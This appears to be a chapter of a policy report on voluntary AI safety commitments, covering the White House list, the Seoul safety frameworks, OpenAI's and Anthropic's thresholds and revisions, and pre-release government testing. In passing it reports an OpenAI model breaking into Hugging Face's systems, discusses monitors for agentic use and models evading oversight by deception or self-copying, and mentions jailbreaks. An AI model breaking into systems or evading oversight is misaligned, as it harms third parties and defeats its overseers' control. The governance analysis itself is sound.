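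The second round is more revealing, because a reader can compare the two texts. On 12 September, Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined, as announced in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Besides the new scope clause, their version has several qualifications that the July one lacks:

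- Companies give attention to each red-teaming subject "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".
- They test models and share information in a manner consistent with privacy law and their contracts.
- Different companies have different responsibilities, depending on their roles in developing and supplying AI.

The first and last of these make sense for such a varied group, since a company that makes image-editing software has little reason to test it for advice on nerve agents. The reference to contracts is riskier because a signatory could agree with a customer to keep a problem confidential and then cite that agreement as a reason not to share it.

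Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). By then the signatories had very different businesses. Wang and colleagues object that some promises made little sense for some of them, such as tighter security for model weights at companies that mostly do not develop models. They recommend separate commitments for each company or for each role in the supply chain.

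### The lists that followed

Michael Depp of CNAS found it conspicuous that none of the governments the White House had consulted had yet issued a similar list. Canada and the G7 issued their own lists within about three months.

Canada's voluntary code of September 2023 covers advanced generative AI systems in general, with no requirement that they be at the frontier. It distinguishes between the developers of a system and the managers who put it into operation, which provides some of the tailoring that Wang and colleagues recommend. The code also adds human oversight as a separate principle, alongside accountability, safety, fairness and robustness.

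The G7 code of conduct, which followed talks known as the Hiroshima process, contains eleven commitments. It keeps much of the White House list, including public reporting and security for model weights, and adds commitments to protect personal data and intellectual property and to work on international technical standards. Wang and colleagues note that companies have not signed the code as they signed some national commitments, although a company can declare that it follows the code, as Anthropic does. The code could apply in many countries, but because it has no list of signatories, the G7 governments cannot point to a particular company's promise.

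In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through a government-backed industry alliance. Like the American companies, they promised to red-team their models and to be open about what the models could and could not do. They also promised to set up internal structures for managing safety, whereas the White House signatories had spoken only of "empowering" their trust and safety teams. Companies in both leading AI countries had now made broadly similar promises, but to different bodies and with no common way of checking them.

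### Vague wording and the case for it

Nobody can show that a company has broken a promise unless it is clear what would count as breaking it. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately answered each question for all 16 companies. They disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, and the ambiguity of the commitments was a core reason. The hardest cases included the promise to protect children. Meta received credit for working with child-safety organisations, but another reader could have withheld it because encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

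The promise on reporting flaws is checkable, but the word "or" weakens it. A company can offer rewards for reports of unsafe behaviour or include its AI systems in an existing bug bounty, which may pay only for ordinary software faults. A year after the announcement, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, said that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies". Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quotes him and reports that the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

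Specific commitments were easier for critics to check. The companies had named self-replication as a subject for red-teaming, so Stein-Perlman could point out that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication. The two sides could then argue about whether one test was an adequate substitute for the other, which is impossible with a commitment as vague as "advancing privacy".

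Defenders of the list see broad wording as necessary for a quick agreement. Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, concedes that it is easy to call the commitments too weak and too vague, but argues that they may have been the strongest steps possible in American politics. She also notes that a court struck down a Maryland law requiring online platforms to publish information about political advertisements, because it compelled speech in breach of the First Amendment. A law requiring AI companies to open their models and data to outsiders might be struck down for the same reason, whereas a company can always choose to do so. Her article also shows how loose drafting can be misread. She reads the list as a promise to build tools that give auditors and researchers access to data and models, but the only tools the companies promised were for recognising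 AI-made content.

The defence is plausible for the most contested subject, the release of model weights. Meta published the weights of some of its most advanced models, most of the other companies were more reluctant to do so, and Ee and O'Brien observed that the seven had not reached a consensus. If the White House had insisted on a rule for releasing weights, it might have lost Meta or delayed the announcement by months. The defence explains much less about the rest of the list. Reed said he moved quickly because of the pace of the technology, but he did not say that officials had accepted vaguer language in return. The September round also gave officials seven more weeks and a new text. They used it to repair the scope clause and add qualifications, but they left the "or" in the bounty promise.

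Wang and colleagues suggest achieving both speed and precision with a short public list and an appendix that states each commitment's goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. For the bounty promise, the appendix might have required each company to open a paid programme within 90 days, cover jailbreaks and dangerous answers from all its publicly available models, and publish each year how many reports it had received and fixed. Meta and OpenAI could have accepted those terms without settling their disagreement about open weights.

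## Having each company write its own safety framework: the Seoul commitments of 2024

On 21 May 2024, ten months after the White House published its list, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies promised to write safety frameworks with their own thresholds and to publish them before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

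The governments also kept the eight White House promises, which one sentence of the Seoul text repeats in shortened form, with the same gaps. Almost all the rest of the text concerns the safety frameworks.

Officials specified the parts that a framework should have, and each company filled them in, so officials no longer needed to find wording on tests and safeguards that suited every company. A company could therefore make much more exact commitments than 16 companies would have agreed on together, and critics could hold it to them. The drawback is that the company also sets the standard by which others judge it, and can change that standard later.

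### From the Bletchley request to Seoul

The method began in September 2023, when Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. They published them on 27 October, according to the UK government's press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The press release refers to six companies, but the government's policy page and a later ministerial statement to the UK Parliament list seven, adding Inflection.

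The request covered nine areas, listed in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Six overlapped with the White House promises. The other three were controls on training data, monitoring for misuse after release, and "responsible capability scaling". Under responsible capability scaling, a company would state in advance which risks it would monitor, whom it would notify if it found them, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow or pause its work. Anthropic had just published such a policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September.

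OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind had a similar document by the Seoul summit. The Seoul commitments largely matched what these two companies and Anthropic were already doing, while the other thirteen signatories had more to do.

Nine of the first 16 signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. Zhipu.ai made the same promises in the same document as its American rivals, whereas the White House list never included a Chinese developer.

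On 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, the UK government added four signatories to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) reported that they were Nvidia, Magic AI and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai.

### The eight paragraphs

The text groups its eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes: companies should manage risks effectively (paragraphs I to V), be accountable for doing so (VI), and be suitably open about it (VII and VIII).

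Under paragraph I, a company assesses the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers the model's capabilities, the setting in which people will use it, how well the safeguards work and, again "as appropriate", test results from outside evaluators and governments. The phrase appears four times in the eight paragraphs, and each time the company decides what is appropriate.

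Under Paragraph II, the central part of the scheme, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate precautions. The company explains how it chose the thresholds, gives specific examples of intolerable situations and monitors how close its models are to crossing a threshold. A footnote lets the company define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk or other factors, as long as someone can assess whether a model has crossed it.

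The choice between risk and capability thresholds appears in a footnote, but it affects what safeguards can achieve. Better safeguards can bring a model back below a risk threshold, such as a one in 10,000 chance per year that someone uses the model in an attack that kills thousands. But a model that has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to coach a novice through making a pathogen, stays across it however good the safeguards are. The Seoul text refers to keeping "risks" below thresholds, which fits risk thresholds, but OpenAI and Anthropic chose capability thresholds. Under their frameworks, when a model crosses a threshold, the company must add safeguards and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, usually without using a number.

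Under paragraph III of the commitments, each company explains how it will choose and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights. Under paragraph IV, it sets out what it will do when a model meets a risk threshold, and it continues only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. In the most demanding promise in the text, companies commit "in the extreme" "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

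The White House list contains no similar promise. The Seoul promise covers development as well as release, so a company could not keep a dangerous model for internal use. Donelan described it more narrowly the next day, speaking of "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models".

The promise still has limits. It applies only if safeguards *cannot* work, so a company that expects to find a good safeguard next month can argue that it may keep training. The company also sets the threshold, measures the model and judges the safeguards. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the commitment to halt dangerous models but added that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

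**Accountability.** Paragraph V commits companies to keep improving their methods, and paragraph VI commits them to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" to the work. Paragraph VI sets no minimum, so an outsider would struggle to say what is sufficient even if everyone agreed on the facts. The facts can also be disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

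**Transparency and commercial secrets.** Under paragraph VII, companies tell the public how they are carrying out the earlier paragraphs, with two exceptions. They may withhold information that would increase risk, such as dangerous instructions that red-teamers obtained from a model, and sensitive commercial information if publishing it would cause harm "disproportionate to the societal benefit". A company should therefore weigh its own loss against the public's gain before withholding a trade secret. It should still share the withheld details with trusted bodies, including its home government, "as appropriate".

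Companies have treated this balancing test differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company redact or summarise results where necessary to protect intellectual property or safety, and does not mention weighing the benefit to society. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if the company heavily redacts a report on a highly capable model, an outside reviewer chosen by Anthropic must see a fuller version and publish a view on whether the redactions were justified.

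Under Paragraph VIII, companies agree to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risks and checking the framework, so a company could comply by saying that none do.

The text defines a company's **home government** as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Home governments may supply test results, advise on thresholds and receive confidential information, but they cannot veto a threshold or a release. Eleven of the 20 signatories have their headquarters in the United States, three in China and two in South Korea. None counts Britain as its home, although Britain co-hosted the summit and did much to bring about the commitments. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent is American. British officials could advise on a threshold only if a company chose to treat them as another trusted body.

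### One threshold in practice: OpenAI and cyberattacks

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for cyberattacks. A model reaches the High level if it removes the bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for example by automatically finding and exploiting useful software flaws. A model equipped with tools reaches the Critical level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

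The table follows the Critical level through the first four paragraphs of the Seoul text.

| Seoul paragraph | What OpenAI wrote in 2025 | What OpenAI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess the risk | automated tests before release, with deeper studies by experts if needed; results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group | which tests to use, which scores count as a warning, and whether to bring in outsiders |
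| II. Set a threshold | the Critical level described above | the wording, how many systems are "many", and whether a model has crossed the line |
| III. Plan safeguards | none yet; "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified them | the standard that ends the halt |
| IV. Act when a model crosses the threshold | the advisory group recommends, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them | whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue |

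OpenAI takes outside advice but doesn't need anyone outside the company to agree before it proceeds. It mentions feedback from academics, the Frontier Model Forum and the US government, and the advisory group can seek independent opinions. OpenAI also tries not to make its models look safer than they are. It tests versions that rarely refuse dangerous requests, and treats the results as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could extract.

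The third row has the weakest entry. A critic noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not specified how it would respond if a model reached the Critical thresholds. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it had no models at that level and expected to update the document before it had one.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Other activities continued, while monitors covered every agentic use of the model and could alert staff to interrupt risky actions. OpenAI also said that it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

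Eleven days later OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Its statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites the Astra results and a separate incident in which one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had by then paused about two weeks of training that prepared models for release and put its largest training run on hold. New monitoring, compulsory for its most capable models during reinforcement learning, added roughly 20% to the computing power needed. The model that broke into Hugging Face had not been monitored this way because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do, which shows that Paragraph I depends on how well a company judges which models need attention.

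On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning, it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report that includes outside evaluations by the UK institute and Apollo Research.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when one thinks Astra reached the Critical level. If it had done so by 7 August, the framework called for OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI halted only part of the work. OpenAI can answer that it had only failed to rule the level out, and that by the time it was sure, it had the safeguards. The framework has no rule for a model that might have crossed a threshold. OpenAI also had to write the standard it would need to meet before resuming.

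Even so, the framework had some effect. OpenAI publicly disclosed a danger that no outsider could have detected, delayed training and accepted a large computing bill. It might have done this without a framework, particularly after the Hugging Face breach, but the 2025 text gave critics something definite to compare its conduct against.

### The thresholds governments meant to share

On the second day of the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They said a model could pose severe risks if it could substantially help non-state groups obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. They planned to work on proposals with companies, academics and civil society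 in time for the Paris summit. China joined the discussions but did not sign the statement.

The Paris summit produced no shared thresholds. Its main declaration was about inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. Companies therefore went ahead with their frameworks without the common reference point that governments had intended to supply. Tech Monitor had already noted at the time of the Seoul summit that the thresholds had no common, precise definition.

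OpenAI and Anthropic both worry about AI that speeds up AI research, but they set different thresholds for it. One of OpenAI's two tests for its Critical level is whether a model can deliver a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. In OpenAI's example, the improvement takes four weeks, which implies that it took about 20 weeks in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. If we ignore the difference between the two baselines, the same improvement would take ten weeks at Anthropic's threshold.

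If models cut the step to seven weeks at both companies, Anthropic would be past its threshold. OpenAI would not have reached this threshold of its own, though it might still reach the Critical level on its other test, a research agent better than any human scientist. The companies also define the worst outcomes differently. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for dangers such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. If both companies described their models as "below our threshold", a regulator could not tell from that which model was safer.

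Yi Zeng, who directs a Chinese centre on long-term AI, had asked at Seoul for thresholds to be "interoperable" so that each company's precautions would protect others too. The obstacle to such thresholds was probably partly scientific. Governments can quickly agree that helping terrorists to make biological weapons is intolerable, but a usable threshold also needs a test that shows when a model can do it. Anthropic (2026), reviewing two and a half years under its own policy, found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

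Governments still bear some of the blame despite this difficulty. They could have agreed on a provisional test, or on a rule for what a company must do while the answer is unclear. OpenAI lacked such a rule in August 2026.

### How companies revised their frameworks

The Seoul text allows companies to change their approaches, and Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. Many changes were small. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

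Larger changes concern what a company must do if its rivals take fewer precautions. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

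OpenAI can easily remain more protective than a careless rival. The judgement about overall risk could restrain OpenAI more, but that test becomes easier to pass once the rival's model is available, because an attacker whom OpenAI turns away can use that model instead. It is good that the clause openly states when OpenAI may relax its requirements, but paragraph IV of the Seoul text has no exception for the behaviour of competitors.

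### Anthropic's decision of February 2026

Anthropic went further in its original policy, writing that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* likewise describes the first version as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place.

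Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. In their place it makes promises that depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
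- If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless. If it judged the industry-wide risk to be high and went ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk was small, it would have to publish a report analyzing its competitors and the benefits of continuing. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, would have to approve the report.

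Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, the ambiguity of its thresholds made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, and federal discussions of safety had made little progress, even though California, New York and the EU had begun to require published frameworks. Third, some of the precautions at higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to take alone, and Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

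These reasons rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic wrote that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

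Critics answered that a promise to pause is worth having because it binds a company even when keeping it is hard. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who followed the policy closely thought that Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises deserved trust. They expected Anthropic to make some effort, but nothing that would interfere much with its business. Thezvi also asks why any other company should make this commitment if Anthropic cannot.

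Anthropic's argument is strongest for measures that no company can take alone, such as defence against the best-resourced state hackers. It is harder to accept for pausing, which a company can always do. The case against pausing depends on the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it, and every developer is inclined to believe this of itself. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before anyone could see what sacrifices keeping it would require. Anthropic had introduced its ASL-3 safeguards by itself in May 2025, at what it called a reasonable cost, which suggests that companies can keep unilateral promises when the burden is moderate.

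Conditional promises could in principle work better than unilateral ones. If every leading developer promised to pause whenever the others did, none would have to fear losing ground by pausing. But each company would need reliable evidence about the others, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which of its scenarios applies. The Seoul text does not appoint anyone to supply that information. Each company decides what to report to the public and shares confidential information, if at all, with its own government.

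Later revisions in 2026 partly tightened the policy. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve its choice of outside reviewers. The same month, after readers had asked, it clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. The clarification added no commitment that readers could hold the company to.

Whether Anthropic breached the Seoul commitments is open to dispute, and the governments appointed nobody to settle it. The text permits the approaches in paragraphs I to VIII to evolve "given the evolving state of the science", provided that companies publish their reasons. The promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model is part of paragraph IV, so on a literal reading it can evolve too. Anthropic published its reasons at length. Its complaint about ambiguous tests concerns the science, but a critic could fairly argue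 that the clause does not cover its other points, which concern politics and competitors.

The Seoul commitments also set no notice period for changes to a company's framework. Anthropic published version 3.0 and its reasons on the day the policy took effect, and OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its thresholds while it was still deciding whether Astra had crossed one. A clause could have required 60 days' notice and barred a company from loosening a threshold while one of its models was close to it. Companies could still have updated their frameworks as the science changed.

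## Arranging government tests before release

Under a safety framework, a company tests its own models. A testing agreement lets a government body test them too, ideally while the company can still fix a model or postpone its release. Britain announced the first such arrangement with a large group of companies at the Bletchley summit. Within six months, people disagreed about whether the companies had promised anything.

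### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

On 2 November 2023, the summit's second day, leaders from ten countries and the EU met nine AI companies to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement, records that they "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks. Developers accepted responsibility for devising and running safety tests. Governments recognised that they had an increasing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models developed in their countries, before and after release. They also planned to hire testers, develop shared methods and, where appropriate, share results with other countries where people would use the model.

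The statement does not commit any company to hand over a model. It does not contain the word "access", a list of models, a deadline for the companies or any signatures.

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) described a firmer arrangement, a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to work together on testing new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. UKTN reported in *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

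Other British accounts went further than the statement. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, and those present committed to work with the new UK institute on tests before release. The summary is the closest thing to a published promise, but British officials wrote it and the companies did not sign it. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in December that the companies had "voluntarily signed up" to allow the tests.

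Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had given MPs the most detailed account a month earlier, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He said all nine companies had signed up and would work with governments, including national security staff, to test their next models for the most extreme risks. When an MP asked whether they had agreed to full access, he referred her to the statement and said it committed them to providing access consistent with such tests. The statement contains no such commitment. He acknowledged that the agreement was non-binding and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

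The companies' statements that day were supportive but general. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he was "excited" to see Britain launch its institute, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither mentioned giving the institute a model before release.

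The companies probably gave some spoken assurance, and nobody published its terms. British officials described the assurance in public several times, which would have been rash if the companies had promised nothing. But a company could sincerely have understood it as a promise to cooperate in general, while officials understood it as a promise to provide the next model. Clifford told MPs that the institute was still negotiating access agreements with the three companies that had promised Sunak early access in June, so Britain had announced the access before it finished negotiating the terms. He called the agreements "very complex documents", full of commercial, intellectual property and security problems.

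### The missing tests of early 2024

On 19 April 2024, Politico reported that of four leading developers, only Google DeepMind had let the UK institute test a model before release, while Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. A newsletter by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, summarises the report and adds that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, without giving the institute any time to test it first.

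The newsletter also gives the companies' explanations. Jack Clark of Anthropic called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that Meta, as an American company, should have to comply only with American regulations. Others at the companies worried about leaks of intellectual property and delays to releases.

The Bletchley statement gives some support to Meta's objection, because it gave each government a role in testing models developed in its own country. On that reading, the US government was responsible for Meta's models and the British government for Google DeepMind's. The statement also preserved the responsibilities of governments wherever people use a model, so Britain could still ask for access, but it could not easily point to a sentence that Meta had breached. Clark's explanation is harder to assess. The access agreements were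 evidently difficult to draft, but Google DeepMind had provided a model, perhaps under terms that would have been less convenient for a company without a London headquarters.

The institute's own statements sounded more positive but did not directly contradict Politico. In February, Hogarth (2024) wrote in *Third progress report* that the institute had begun testing "models from leading AI companies" before release, which suggests that several companies were involved. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published in May, mentioned "real engagement" from the leading companies but pre-release tests on only one frontier model. The first results the institute published, from an exercise in April, concerned models already on the market.

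In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government to list the models that the institute had tested before release, summarise the findings, say whether any developer had declined to make a requested change, and name any company that had refused access. The committee called Bletchley a "reported agreement" in the report, but its press release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dropped the qualification and treated a refusal as a breach of the agreement.

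A general election delayed the government's response until January 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the government was still working to secure access agreements for tests before and after release, fourteen months after Sunak announced such agreements. It also planned legislation to put the institute on a statutory footing, though mainly to strengthen its role in voluntary cooperation.

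This episode is weak evidence for the Center for AI Safety's conclusion that companies could not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflicted with their business interests, though the conclusion may be true. Readers of the newsletter disputed whether the companies had made a commitment. One suspected that it was only the vague statement from the summit. Another thought that, if so, the companies would surely have told Politico. In their reported explanations, the companies did not deny making a promise. The episode is better evidence that a government should not announce access until it has a document setting out what the company will provide.

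### The American agreements of August 2024

The US AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to evaluate models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks.

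These agreements improved on Bletchley because each company had signed a document that named the body receiving access. They also included access after release, so the institute could re-examine a model when a new risk emerged or when it had developed a better test.

The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The two governments had agreed that spring to make their institutes' testing compatible. This arrangement was a practical answer to Meta's objection, because an American company could deal mainly with its own government and still benefit from British expertise. It might also reduce duplication. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, warns that companies could face overlapping tests if every government develops competing standards.

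The institute did not publish the memoranda, so outsiders do not know what made a model "major", how many days of access the institute would get, whether it could test a model without safeguards, what it could publish without permission, or how a company could end the arrangement. Keeping details of a company's security secret is reasonable, because they could help a thief. Publishing the definition of "major new model" would not carry that risk, and without it outsiders cannot tell whether a company has withheld a model it should have shared.

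### The terms of access

A drafter has at least seven terms to settle. The table contrasts loose wording with wording that would let both sides check compliance. The time periods are examples.

| Term | Loose wording | Checkable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | major new models | the version planned for release, with a repeat test if the company retrains it or gives it new tools |
| Time | before release | 20 working days, counted from the day the testers' access works |
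| Depth | access for evaluation | the public version and one without safeguards, with no record kept of the testers' prompts |
| Staff | suitable experts | cleared testers with no shares in any AI developer, and a cleared contact at the company |
| Confidentiality | appropriate protection | a list of what each side must protect, for how long, and who else may see it |
| Publication | results where possible | a summary within 30 days of release, from which the company may remove only listed secrets |
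| Delay | feedback to the company | a written answer to every serious finding before release |

**The model version** matters because a small change can invalidate test results. *Safety first?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies AI and society, warns of a "bait-and-switch", in which testers examine one version and the public gets another. This can happen without deceit. If a company gives testers its model on 1 March, retrains it on 15 March to improve its coding, and releases it on 22 March, the cybersecurity results describe a model that nobody will use. Waiting for the final version would solve this but leave only a week for testing. The best compromise is probably to test an early version at length, then briefly repeat the most important tests on the final one.

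Commercial pressure limits the **time** available for testing. OpenAI could test GPT-4 at length because it had no serious competitor selling a similar chatbot, but Clifford expected commercial pressure to make this unlikely for its successor. Few companies would therefore agree to a government test lasting months. The voluntary framework in Trump's June 2026 order provides for access up to 30 days before release. This maximum protects the company, but a tester needs a minimum period, which should pause if the connection fails or the company replaces the model.

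**Depth of access** ranges from typing questions into a chatbot to holding the model's weights. In 2023 Britain did not ask for weights. Under Clifford's principle, officials should be able to test a model in every form the public would get. If a company sold only a chatbot, officials would test the chatbot. If customers could fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), officials would fine-tune it too. If anyone could download it, officials would test the full model.

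The principle is sensible for judging what an ordinary customer could do on release day, but not what someone could do after getting past the safeguards or stealing the weights. Testers therefore also need a version without the safeguards, much as OpenAI's own testers use versions that rarely refuse. The Ada Lovelace Institute objects that testers could usually only send prompts to the model through a software connection and could not examine its training data. Without the data, it argues, testers will struggle to tell whether a model has dangerous abilities that their prompts failed to reveal. Companies guard training data closely for commercial and legal reasons, so access to it will probably be the hardest kind to obtain by agreement.

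Staff need security clearance because some of the tests use secret information. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run national security evaluations, which require "very sensitive knowledge" of, for example, how attackers operate. The company also needs a contact with clearance, because otherwise officials could not tell it about some of the flaws it needs to fix.

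Conflicts of interest were hard to avoid in a field this small, and clearance does not prevent them. Hogarth, the UK institute's unpaid chair, had invested in AI companies. Sarah Munby, the department's most senior civil servant, told MPs in December 2023 that she had gone through every line of his portfolio with him. She said he had agreed to sell all the holdings related to the institute's work at their value on the day of his appointment. The department did not plan to publish a list. "We just have to take your word for it," one MP replied. A company might reasonably want more assurance before showing its next product to someone who could have a stake in a rival.

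**Confidentiality** has to protect both the company's designs and release plans and the institute's test questions. The questions could reveal what the government knows about weapons, and they would lose their value as a test if the company trained its next model on them. Clifford said the UK institute's agreements already provided "logging-free access", so that its prompts would not feed into any later model.

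The British arrangement is weakest on publication. In October 2025, the AI minister told Parliament in a written answer that the institute had tested over 30 models, but did not say how many of the tests came before release (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). Three months later, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

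That answer is hard to defend for a model that is on sale, because a yes or no would reveal no trade secrets or weapons knowledge. Bad publicity is almost the only penalty for refusing a voluntary test, and a government that keeps refusals secret removes it.

**Power to delay a release** is the most contested term, and neither institute obtained it. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares the voluntary regime to drug testing in which the manufacturer sets the standards and no regulator can refuse approval. It wants legislation to let the UK institute and other regulators block a release. Some participants at Bletchley had raised the similar idea of requiring models to pass through "gates" before deployment.

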